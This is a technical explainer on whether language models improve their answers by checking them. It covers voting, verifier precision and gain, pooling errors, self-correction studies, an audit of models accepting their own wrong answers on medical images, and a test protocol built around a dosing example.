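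On the first set of lists, the method cut the average number of wrong names per answer from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of correct names by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. The trade-off was better for short biographies, where an extra step compared each answer with the draft. The share of facts that an automatic fact-checker supported rose from 56% to 71%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. The biographies therefore contained roughly half as many unsupported facts and only slightly fewer supported ones.

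Self-verification still depends on the model answering its own questions correctly. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data the procedure can confirm wrong answers, especially in fields like engineering, where information is specialised and changes often. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' test, a commercial system that looked up information did better on very rare facts. Likewise, asking the dosing model separately for the dose per kilogram helps only if it reproduces the leaflet's figure correctly.

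### What each method costs

The table compares the methods on a question with two numbers. It assumes five samples with two different answers among them and four reasoning steps per sample. FOBAR uses eight repetitions per backward question, as in the paper. Chain-of-Verification works on one draft with four questions.

| Method | What the model checks | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Nothing; a program counts the answers | 5 |
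| True-false check | Whether the candidate fits the facts in the question | 27 |
| Condition masking | Whether the candidate leads back to each number | 47 |
| FOBAR | Whether the candidate leads back to each number, combined with its votes | 37 |
| SelfCheck | Whether the model gets the same result when it redoes each step | 85 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Whether separate answers agree with the facts in the draft | 7 |

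These call counts are only a rough guide to the computation required, since some calls produce much more text than others. Many of the calls can run at the same time, so 85 calls need not take 17 times as long as five. For a question with a short, definite answer, the natural first step is to use the same amount of computation on a larger vote and see whether accuracy is still rising. Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy soon stopped improving as the vote grew, and a check is more attractive after that point.

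### When every candidate is wrong

Majority voting, condition masking, FOBAR and SelfCheck all choose from answers the model has already produced. If none of those answers is correct, even a perfect verifier can't return a correct one. The methods still return an answer, because some candidate always has the highest score.

In tests by Jiang and colleagues, majority voting with GPT-3.5-Turbo failed on 505 of 4,076 problems. In 211 of these, none of the ten samples had the right answer. The other 294 had at least one correct sample, so choosing that sample could have solved them. FOBAR reduced these 294 failures to 240 but fixed none of the 211. Its accuracy over all the problems was 88.9%, compared with 87.6% for majority voting. A perfect verifier would have reached 94.8%.

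More samples can raise that ceiling. If each sample has a probability $p$ of being right, the probability that all $K$ samples are wrong is

$$P(\text{no correct candidate})=(1-p)^K$$

If a model has a probability $p$ of 10% of answering a question correctly, the chance that all its samples are wrong is 59% with five samples and 1.5% with 40. But a correct answer that appears four times in 40 will probably lose a vote among the samples, so the verifier has to recognise it among many wrong ones. If $p$ is zero because the model lacks the necessary fact, extra samples don't help.

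Chain-of-Verification is a partial exception, because the model writes a new answer after the checks. In a test on questions with several short answers, it made fewer mistakes and also produced more of the correct answers. A wrong draft can therefore lead to a right answer, provided the model can supply the missing fact and one of its checking questions happens to cover it.

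## Measuring whether checking improves the answers

Whether a verifier improves the final answers depends on how often it accepts correct answers, how often it accepts wrong ones and how accurate the solver is. Testers can measure all three on problems with known answers, but some common ways of combining them make checking look much more useful than it is.

### Precision and verifier gain

Suppose the solver answers a share $a$ of questions correctly, and the verifier has a true acceptance rate of $t$ and a false acceptance rate of $f$. Out of all the answers, $at$ are correct and accepted, and $(1-a)f$ are wrong and accepted. The verifier's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct, is therefore

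$$\text{precision}=\frac{at}{at+(1-a)f}$$

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines the verifier gain as the precision minus the solver's accuracy $a$.

If a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, then out of 100 answers the verifier accepts 54 correct ones and 12 wrong ones. Its precision is 82%, a gain of 22 percentage points over the solver's accuracy. If the verifier instead accepts 70% of wrong answers, it accepts 28 of them, so precision falls to 66% and the gain to 6 points. A verifier that accepts 90% of both kinds gives no gain, because 60% of the accepted answers are correct, the same as before checking.

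Language models used as judges can fall between these two cases. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight such judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. On average, the judges accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. At those rates, if the solver is right 60% of the time, 73% of the accepted answers are correct.

The formula is easier to reason about in terms of odds:

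$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $t/f$. In the first example, raising $t$ from 90% to 100% would raise the odds by only a ninth, while halving $f$ from 30% to 15% would double them. Reducing false acceptances is therefore usually the better way to improve a verifier that already accepts most correct answers.

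A verifier's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, can be a poor guide to its usefulness. Suppose the solver is right 90% of the time. A verifier that accepts every answer is 90% accurate but has a gain of zero. A stricter verifier that accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones is only 72% accurate, but its precision is 98%, a gain of 8 points over the solver alone. It rejects 30% of the correct answers, which matters little if the solver can easily produce more.

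### Retrying until an answer passes

Precision describes what the user receives only if the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts something. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a limited number of attempts. If the solver has the same chance $a$ of answering a question correctly each time, and the program makes $N$ attempts and returns one of the accepted answers at random, the probability of returning a correct answer is

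$$P_N=\frac{at}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right),\qquad s=at+(1-a)f$$

where $s$ is the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt. For the verifier with a false acceptance rate of 30%, this gives 54% with one attempt, 72% with two and 81% with four. More attempts bring it closer to the precision of 82% but never above it.

With one attempt, the user gets fewer correct answers than the 60% they would get without a verifier, because the verifier rejects some correct answers and nothing replaces them. Iyengar found this effect in data on a programming agent that fixes real software bugs. The agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs with one attempt at each, but only 25.1% after a model filtered out the attempts it rated unlikely to work.

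### How pooling overstates the benefit

The formula for $P_N$ applies to one question, or to many questions that are equally hard for the solver. Real sets of questions vary in difficulty. Suppose half of the questions are easy and the solver gets 90% of them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 10% right. Suppose also that the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones in both groups. The table shows what happens to 100 answers from each group.

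| | Easy | Hard | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Wrong and accepted | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Precision | 96% | 25% | 75% |

If the program retries each problem until the verifier accepts an answer, it ends with a correct answer on 96% of the easy problems and 25% of the hard ones, an average of about 61%. The solver gets 50% right without help, so the real gain is about 11 points, rather than the 25 points estimated from the pooled figures.

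The two figures differ because they weight easy and hard problems differently. Of the 120 accepted answers in the table, 84 are to easy problems, so easy problems dominate the pooled precision. With retries, every problem ends up with one answer, and half of those answers are to hard problems. The pooled figure would be correct for a service that tried each question once and gave no answer if the verifier rejected the attempt. That service would answer 60% of the questions, and 75% of its answers would be right.

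Lu and colleagues compute precision over the whole set of problems, so their verifier gain has this weakness. They tested it against real retries for 144 solver-verifier pairings of 12 models. The solver kept producing answers until the verifier accepted one, up to ten attempts. The predicted gains correlated with the real ones, and more strongly with ten attempts than with three. This supports using the measure to rank pairings, but it doesn't show that the predicted gains are the right size, because doubling them all would leave the correlation unchanged.

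Iyengar found a related error in forecasts of how much it would help to have nine judges vote on each answer instead of one, using GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Forecasts that used the same acceptance rates for every question predicted gains of 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points with 4, 16 and 64 candidate answers, but the real gains were 1.2, 3.3 and 4.8 points. The judges' acceptance rates varied with the difficulty of the question, and forecasts that accounted for this variation were within 0.2 points of the real gains.

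### The ceiling on resampling

In Iyengar's data, 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct included a correct answer for 98% of 128 competition problems, but the accuracy of a majority vote over the samples stayed near 43%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied how far a verifier can close this gap in programming. They used the short test suites of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier, and much longer suites to decide which programs were correct. One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded decimals down to whole numbers. It passed the short suite because that suite contained only whole numbers.

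A wrong program that passes the tests once would pass every time, and drawing more samples does not make the tests stricter. The precision of the tests therefore limits accuracy, however much computation is available. Among the programs that passed, a larger share of those from weaker models were wrong. For many of these models, the limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they could not have matched it with any number of retries.

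Stroebl and colleagues also found that extra attempts can reduce the overall benefit if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. They scored each correct program as 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, and counted zero when nothing passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even though the score deducted nothing for computation. The best limit was often below ten at other penalties too.

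They attribute this to differences in difficulty between problems. They describe Llama 3.1 8B with a simple model in which 58% of problems are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The first attempt therefore has a 56% chance of being correct and passing, and an 11% chance of being wrong and passing. If it fails the tests, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 42% to 83%. If the second attempt also fails, the third is more likely to be wrong and pass (21%) than to be correct and pass (15%).

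With these numbers, the best limit is two attempts if a wrong program is as bad as a correct one is good, and one attempt if it is twice as bad. If it is ten times as bad, the user should not use the model at all. But the best limit was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family, especially when the penalty for a wrong program was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

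Iyengar's results on the same kind of test give the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong programs that pass. On HumanEval, the short tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Like a judge's error rates, a false acceptance rate measured with one solver may therefore not apply to another. These results need not contradict those of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time, the weak one 10%, and the tests pass every correct program. Then about 3% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. The strong model's share is lower because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though they are harder to catch.

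### Which models and tasks gain from checking

Lu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of solvers and verifiers, testing 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Three benchmarks contained generated puzzles (Sudoku, logic formulas and matrix multiplication), two contained school mathematics problems, and four contained questions about common sense, science and other subjects. The verifier read the problem and the solver's answer, reasoned about it and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". The prompt always described the answer as a student's, so it did not indicate when a model was checking its own answer.

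One study compared self-verification with checking by another model from the same family, such as a larger version, and with checking by a model from a different family. Self-verification improved the answers least, and cross-family checking improved them most. Models that were better at solving problems also gave more accurate verdicts overall. But they accepted more of their own wrong answers and of those from their own family, and slightly fewer of those from other families. Better solvers therefore did not gain more from checking their own answers.

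To see whether similarity between models could explain this, Lu and colleagues converted the solutions of 12 models into vectors and measured how close the vectors were. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Among pairs from different families, greater similarity was also associated with a smaller gain. A second measure of similarity, based on the probability the verifier assigned to the solver's text, showed the same trends.

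Part of the advantage of cross-family checking may come from including weaker solvers, which have more room to improve. A solver that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points. A strong model that checks itself always faces this limit, whereas the cross-family average for the same model includes many weaker solvers. The false acceptance rate is not limited in this way, so it is better evidence of a bias towards similar answers. It is still not conclusive, because a strong model's mistakes may be harder for any verifier to spot.

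Checking also helped more on Sudoku, logic formulas and the two sets of mathematics problems than on questions that depend on knowledge. Looking for repeated digits in a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving the puzzle, but checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as stating it. Matrix multiplication also gained less, perhaps because the verifier has to redo much of the calculation.

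### Why an earlier study found gains that grew with scale

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had found that larger models benefit more from checking their own answers, which seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' results. Their main measure, the generation-verification gap, is the accuracy of the answers that remain after filtering minus the accuracy of the original answers. For a verifier that accepts or rejects, it is close to the verifier gain, except that Song and colleagues compute it for each problem and then take the average:

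$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\text{precision}_i-a_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of problems, $a_i$ is the solver's accuracy on problem $i$, and $\text{precision}_i$ is the verifier's precision on that problem. In the example with easy and hard problems, the gap is 11 points, so it avoids the pooling error.

What grew with scale was a different measure, the relative gap. It divides each problem's gain by the largest gain possible:

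$$\text{relative gap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{precision}_i-a_i}{1-a_i}$$

The relative gap can grow as models improve even if checking corrects fewer answers. If checking raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, the relative gap is a quarter. If it raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, the relative gap is a half, although the absolute gap is 5 points instead of 10. Song and colleagues found that the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used in pre-training when the model reasoned about each answer and then scored it. The absolute gap showed no such trend. In one comparison of Qwen-2 models, this check raised accuracy by 2.8 points for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 2.1 points for the one with 72 billion.

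The studies also used different models. Song and colleagues' main experiments used only base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Lu and colleagues found that this additional training made Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models better solvers, but also made them accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from self-verification. It increased the gains from checking answers from other model families.

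Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving the problem. They searched the solvers' outputs for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". At least one appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because a model can write "wait" without doing a useful check, and the families differ in many other ways. A stronger test would be to stop a model from checking while it solves and measure whether a separate check then helps more.

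Both studies found that the benefit of checking depends on the task. On trivia questions, Song and colleagues found gaps of less than 1 point for every Qwen-2 model in their main comparison, although the largest model answered 41% correctly. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, self-verification raised the largest model's accuracy from 9% to 26%, but the 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing. Even when an answer is easy to check in principle, the model has to be able to carry out the check.

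### Checking facts

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a larger gap for facts. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open-weight models on sentences stating them. The models learned to recognise a correct fact before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented facts declined faster than their ability to check them.

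The same pattern appeared with real facts and commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score half of the time. When asked to check scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. It was good at both recalling and checking widely reported data, such as recent stock-market prices, and poor at both for old lottery numbers. It checked better than it recalled for facts in between, which it had probably seen only a few times in training. More reasoning effort did not close this gap.

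With these rates, the precision formula would give 87%, a gain of 37 points. That figure probably doesn't apply to self-verification, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores. A model already finds its own wrong answer plausible, so it may well accept that answer more often than a wrong score supplied by someone else. Song and colleagues ran a more relevant test, though on older models. They had models check their own answers to trivia questions and found almost no gain. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether a model could use its checks to choose among several of its own answers.

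They also found that models can accept outdated facts. After further training changed an invented fact, the models gave the new answer when asked, but still accepted the old one as correct too. Similarly, commercial models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. If the leaflet in the dosing example changed from 15 to 10 mg per kilogram, a model might therefore answer 180 mg for the 18 kg child and still accept 270 mg when asked to check it.

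### Comparing a check with a vote at equal cost

A gain over a single answer, like the one in Weng and colleagues' main comparison, justifies a check only if the check also beats a majority vote that uses the same amount of computation.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison on 100 GPQA questions. The paper's system rewrites a solution as a series of small steps, has language models judge each step, and then either certifies the answer or declines to give one. The solver's first answers were right 56% of the time, and the certified answers were right 88% of the time. Certification appears to add 31 points, although it covered only 35% of attempts.

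The system wrote about 45,000 tokens per question, roughly as many as eight ordinary solutions. Gupta and colleagues therefore took a vote over eight solutions and kept only the questions with the most agreement, also 35% of the total. The vote was right on 83% of these. The two methods differed by 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so it's unclear from this test which was better. Most of the apparent benefit came from answering only the questions on which the system was confident, which a vote can also do.

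The comparison also depends on which tokens are counted. If it had included the tokens the models read as well as those they wrote, voting could have used 19 solutions instead of eight. With 30 solutions, which used about 1.6 times the system's total tokens, voting reached 93% on 41% of the questions under a slightly different agreement rule.

A check can also be used to overrule the vote. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, count separately the wrong votes that a check corrects and the right votes that it spoils. If it corrects $R$ votes and spoils $D$ out of $N$, accuracy changes by

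$$\Delta A=\frac{R-D}{N}$$

In one test, three open-weight reasoning models answered 150 competition problems, with 16 samples for each vote. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one sample was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the samples only 43% of the time, so choosing a different sample could not have corrected the other 57% of wrong votes.

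In another experiment, the same model judged each of the five leading answers four times. The check replaced the answer chosen by vote only if the model rejected that answer all four times and accepted one alternative all four times. This raised accuracy by 0.1 points.

Counting corrected and spoiled answers separately can show differences that are not visible in overall accuracy. Ma and Zhang also had the models write eight programs per problem, and replaced the voted answer if enough of the programs agreed on a different one. Requiring five programs to agree corrected 2.8 of every 100 voted answers and spoiled 0.7, while requiring six corrected 2.6 and spoiled none. The overall gains were similar, but a user who already relies on the vote might strongly prefer the second rule.

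### A test protocol

A hospital that wants to know whether self-verification improves its dosing model could run the following test.

1. **Collect labelled problems.** The hospital samples questions as it did for its certificate and works out the correct doses from the leaflets. It sets some questions aside for choosing prompts and thresholds, and uses the others only for the final comparison. Labels are hard to replace. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) tried to estimate false acceptance rates from how often a verifier accepted each answer when asked repeatedly. For all eight configurations of Qwen models, the estimates were too low, by 16 to 31 points.

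2. **Save many answers to each question.** With 64 stored answers per question, the hospital can work out how votes of 5, 10 or 40 would have done without querying the model again. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) shows how to calculate the average result over all possible subsets from the answer counts alone.

3. **Run the check on the saved answers.** For each question, the hospital records how often the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers. It then simulates the whole procedure, including retries and what happens when no answer passes, because pooled rates can exaggerate the gain.

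4. **Give the vote the same budget.** The budget should include every call that the check makes, such as those that rewrite a question, and all the tokens that the model reads and writes. If five answers and their checks cost as much as 45 answers, the comparison is with a vote of 45.

5. **Separate the results by difficulty.** The hospital can group questions by how often the solver gets them right, using different samples from those it scores. Otherwise, a question on which the solver was lucky would count as easy, and its score would look better than it should. The vote needs this breakdown as much as the check does, since *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting made small models less accurate on most hard science problems.

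6. **Report more than the final accuracy.** The results should include the accuracy of a single answer, of the vote and of the check, and the share of questions with at least one correct candidate. They should also state how many votes the check corrected and how many it spoiled.

7. **Calculate intervals by question.** Gupta and colleagues had 105 certified answers in their main test, but these came from only 47 different problems, so the answers were not independent. They used a bootstrap, which draws a new set of problems at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the result thousands of times. Each problem keeps all its answers together, and the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

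A rough formula shows how many questions the hospital needs. If the check corrects a share $c$ of all the votes and spoils a share $b$, and the hospital runs each method once on $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{c+b-(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the check corrects 5% of the votes and makes 3% wrong, for a gain of 2 percentage points. With 200 questions, the 95% interval is about −1.9 to 5.9 points, so the hospital could not tell whether the check helps. With 1,000 questions, the interval is about 0.3 to 3.7 points. Each difficulty group has fewer questions and therefore a wider interval, so a hospital that mainly cares about hard questions should collect more of them.

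## When a model accepts its own mistakes

Self-verification is least useful when the verifier repeats the solver's mistake, which is a particular risk when one model does both jobs. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models often became less accurate after checking their own answers. Newer models do better on some tasks, but a large 2026 audit found that small models accepted most of their own wrong answers about medical images.

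### Early negative results

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer. (This Huang is not the lead author of the 2023 survey.) They prompted each model for an answer, then for a review of it, then for a new answer based on the review, and repeated the last two steps once.

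Earlier papers had reported large gains from this procedure, but in their experiments it stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the known correct answer, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with and without this stopping rule. CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

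| Model and questions | First answer | Stopping once the answer is right | No outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Even the gains in the third column require little skill at correction. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that guessed twice among the remaining four would fix half of the wrong answers, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

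Without outside help, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K questions. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Llama-2 solved 62.0% of the GSM8K questions at first, and between 43.5% and 58.0% after one round of review, depending on which of three wordings of the review prompt it received.

Huang and colleagues found another flaw in a test where the model had to write sentences using a list of concepts. An earlier paper had reported that self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but its review prompt explained the task better than its first prompt. With a better first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before self-correction and 75.1 after it.

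*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) uses tasks whose answers a simple program can check without error. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with misleading names for the actions and objects.

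GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each kind. In one version, it also checked each answer, and rejected answers went back to it with the criticism for up to 15 rounds. In another, the external program checked the answers and reported the first error. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of problems solved, and the last two give GPT-4's acceptance rates as a verifier.

| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 checks | Program checks | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
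|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 79% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 4% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 85% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 3% | 0.5% |

On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's main fault as a verifier was rejecting correct answers. The loop then continued until it ran out of rounds and returned a later, often worse, attempt. Nearly 80% of GPT-4's verdicts on Mystery Blocksworld were right, but only because most of the proposed plans were wrong.

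The program's feedback mattered less than its reliability. When Stechly and colleagues removed the feedback and repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer, up to 15 times, GPT-4 solved 40% of the colouring problems and 68% of the Blocksworld problems. Detailed feedback clearly helped only in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when the program named the first error and 60% when it reported only that the plan was wrong.

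### What changed with later models

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from this kind of test on five newer models. The clearest gains were on satisfiability problems, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Self-correction raised accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. It turned right answers into wrong ones in at most 2.1% of cases.

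Self-correction had mixed results on questions that are harder to check. On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of about one percentage point. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Self-correction helped more on the types of BBEH problem that two other models had rated as easier to verify.

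Stav and colleagues suggest that the strongest model gained little because it already answered well or because it checked its work while reasoning. Lu and colleagues also proposed the second reason. The first reason can't explain the model's small gain on Humanity's Last Exam, where only 34% of its first answers were right.

They compared self-correction only with a single answer. *CORE* (2026) also compares it with a vote over eight answers, which used more tokens than the self-correction loop. In both sets of results, self-correction did better than the vote on a block-planning task (55.0% against 48.0%, and 59.5% against 54.5%) but worse on Game of 24 and on two sets of maths problems.

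### An audit on medical images

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open-weight vision-language models, three of them built for medicine, on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then judged that answer in a fresh session, given the image, the question and the proposed answer. A text-only model determined which answers were correct by comparing them with the reference answers, and a human expert agreed with 98 of 100 of its decisions.

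On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The rate ranged from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. The reported balanced accuracy of 55.2% implies that they accepted about 81% of correct answers, so a model's approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.15.

These rates may not apply to larger models or to other kinds of questions. In a smaller comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones.

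The damage grew when the models used their own verdicts as feedback. In a five-round loop, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong and accepted. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct.

### Separating own errors from general leniency

A model might accept its own wrong answers because it accepts almost anything. Its wrong answers might also be unusually plausible, so that any verifier would accept them. To rule out both explanations, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had written each one. This produced 122,364 judgements. They then fitted a statistical model that, in simplified form, is

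$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})}=v_i+g_j+s_i\,\mathbf{1}[i=j]$$

Here $v_i$ is the leniency of verifier $i$, $g_j$ is the plausibility of model $j$'s wrong answers, and $s_i$ is the extra effect when verifier $i$ judges its own wrong answers. The full version also allows for differences between datasets and questions.

Suppose model A accepts 80% of its own wrong answers and 60% of model B's, while B accepts 40% of A's and 50% of its own. A's odds of accepting are six times B's on A's wrong answers (4 versus 0.67), but only 1.5 times B's on B's wrong answers (1.5 versus 1). If acceptance depended only on how lenient the model is and how plausible the answer is, these two ratios would be equal. Instead, they differ by a factor of four, as they would if each model's odds of accepting an answer doubled when the answer was its own.

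In the audit, a verifier's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own than when it came from another model, and the difference was statistically significant for all six models. At these ratios, a verifier that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own comparable wrong answers.

A further test used equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. The models favoured their own answers in both groups, but the preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong ones, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 12.0. This difference varied widely, from 26 points for Gemma-4 to −7 for Phi-4, so it's unclear how general it is.

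### Solving the question again

One possible remedy is to hide the proposed answer and have the model solve the question again. When Jin and colleagues tried this on wrong answers, the model repeated the same error or gave a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. In a stricter count, only 8.3% of the new answers were correct.

Some of this repetition may come from the settings. A related test used the original prompt at temperature zero, which leaves a model little room to answer differently. Even so, agreement between two attempts by the same model is weak evidence that either is right.

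Their repair, called MirageCheck, uses the second attempt to find something specific to look for. Suppose the model has accepted an answer that places a mass in the left lung:

1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer, and this time places the mass in the right lung. A separate call, which doesn't include the image, turns the disagreement into a neutral question about which side the mass is on.
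2. **Measure.** In a fresh session, the model receives the image and the neutral question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
3. **Bind.** In another session, the model receives the recorded observation and the two answers in random order. It picks the answer that the observation supports, without knowing which one it originally accepted. The program withdraws the acceptance if the model picks the other answer.

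This reduced false acceptance from 71.0% to 44.8%, averaged by model. The best competing method, in which the model described the image before seeing the proposed answer, had a rate of 59.4%. The paper's averages by dataset give 39.5% instead of 44.8%, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

The repaired check also accepted fewer correct answers, about 65% instead of 81%, but greater strictness explains only part of the improvement. On one dataset, randomly withdrawing the same number of acceptances lowered balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 55.3%, while the repair raised it to 64.2%.

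The repaired check is still weak. If 41% of a model's answers are correct, roughly the average in the feedback experiment, the repair raises precision from about 44% to 50%. In that experiment, five rounds with the ordinary check lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%, while with the repaired check it stayed about the same, at 41.3%. The repair takes about nine requests per answer.

### Four causes of false acceptance

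It helps to find out why a model accepts a wrong answer, because the remedy depends on the cause. Suppose the correct dose is 180 mg and the dosing model has accepted a wrong one.

| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model recalls 15 mg per kilogram instead of 10 | Add the leaflet's figure to the prompt |
| Repeated misreading | The model takes a weight in pounds for kilograms, both when solving and when checking | Restate the weight in kilograms |
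| Preference for familiar text | The model accepts 270 mg in its own wording but not in another model's | Have another model rewrite the answer without changing the dose |
| Agreement with whatever is proposed | The model accepts 180 mg in one session and 270 mg in another | Propose incompatible answers in separate sessions |

If a change makes the model reject the wrong answer, that suggests the corresponding cause. The tester should try the same change with correct answers too, because it might just make the model stricter. More than one cause can affect the same answer. A faulty method that the model repeats, as in the earlier discount example, is much like a misreading, and the tester can check for it by supplying the right method.

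The audit found strong signs that at least one model tends to agree with the answers it is shown. Jin and colleagues took 255 answers that Phi-4 had accepted and, for each one, proposed a conflicting answer to the same question. Phi-4 also accepted the conflicting answer in 73% of cases. When the two answers were "yes" and "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases.

When a model repeats an error with the proposed answer hidden, neither agreement nor familiar wording can explain it, which suggests missing knowledge or misreading. But supplying the missing information doesn't always help. In another experiment, five models judged where a marked region lay in an image, for example in the left or right half. Even when the prompt gave the horizontal position of the region's centre, which was enough to settle the question, only 60% of their verdicts were correct, compared with 55% without it.

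The audit doesn't show why models favour their own errors in particular. Either shared misreadings or familiar wording could produce that result, and telling them apart would require the rewriting test in the table.

### Why ten checks are not ten independent checks

Suppose the dosing model gives 100 wrong doses and checks each one ten times. In 60 cases the model has the wrong figure for the medicine, so every check accepts the dose. The other 40 are arithmetic slips, and each check has a 10% chance of accepting one. A single check therefore accepts 64 of the 100 wrong doses on average.

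All ten checks accept the 60 doses based on the wrong figure, so requiring ten approvals instead of one only reduces false acceptance from 64% to 60%. If the checks were independent and each accepted 64% of wrong doses, the chance of all ten accepting a given wrong dose would be $0.64^{10}$, or about 1.2%.

The correlation between two checks of the same wrong answer measures this dependence:

$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{both accept})-f^2}{f(1-f)}$$

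where $f$ is the false acceptance rate of a single check. A tester can estimate it by running the check twice on each of a set of answers known to be wrong. In the example, both checks accept 60.4% of the wrong doses, so $\rho$ is about 0.84. For estimating how often the model accepts wrong doses, $n$ such checks of one dose carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent checks of different doses. Ten checks are therefore worth about 1.2, and even an unlimited number would be worth no more than $1/\rho$, which is also about 1.2.

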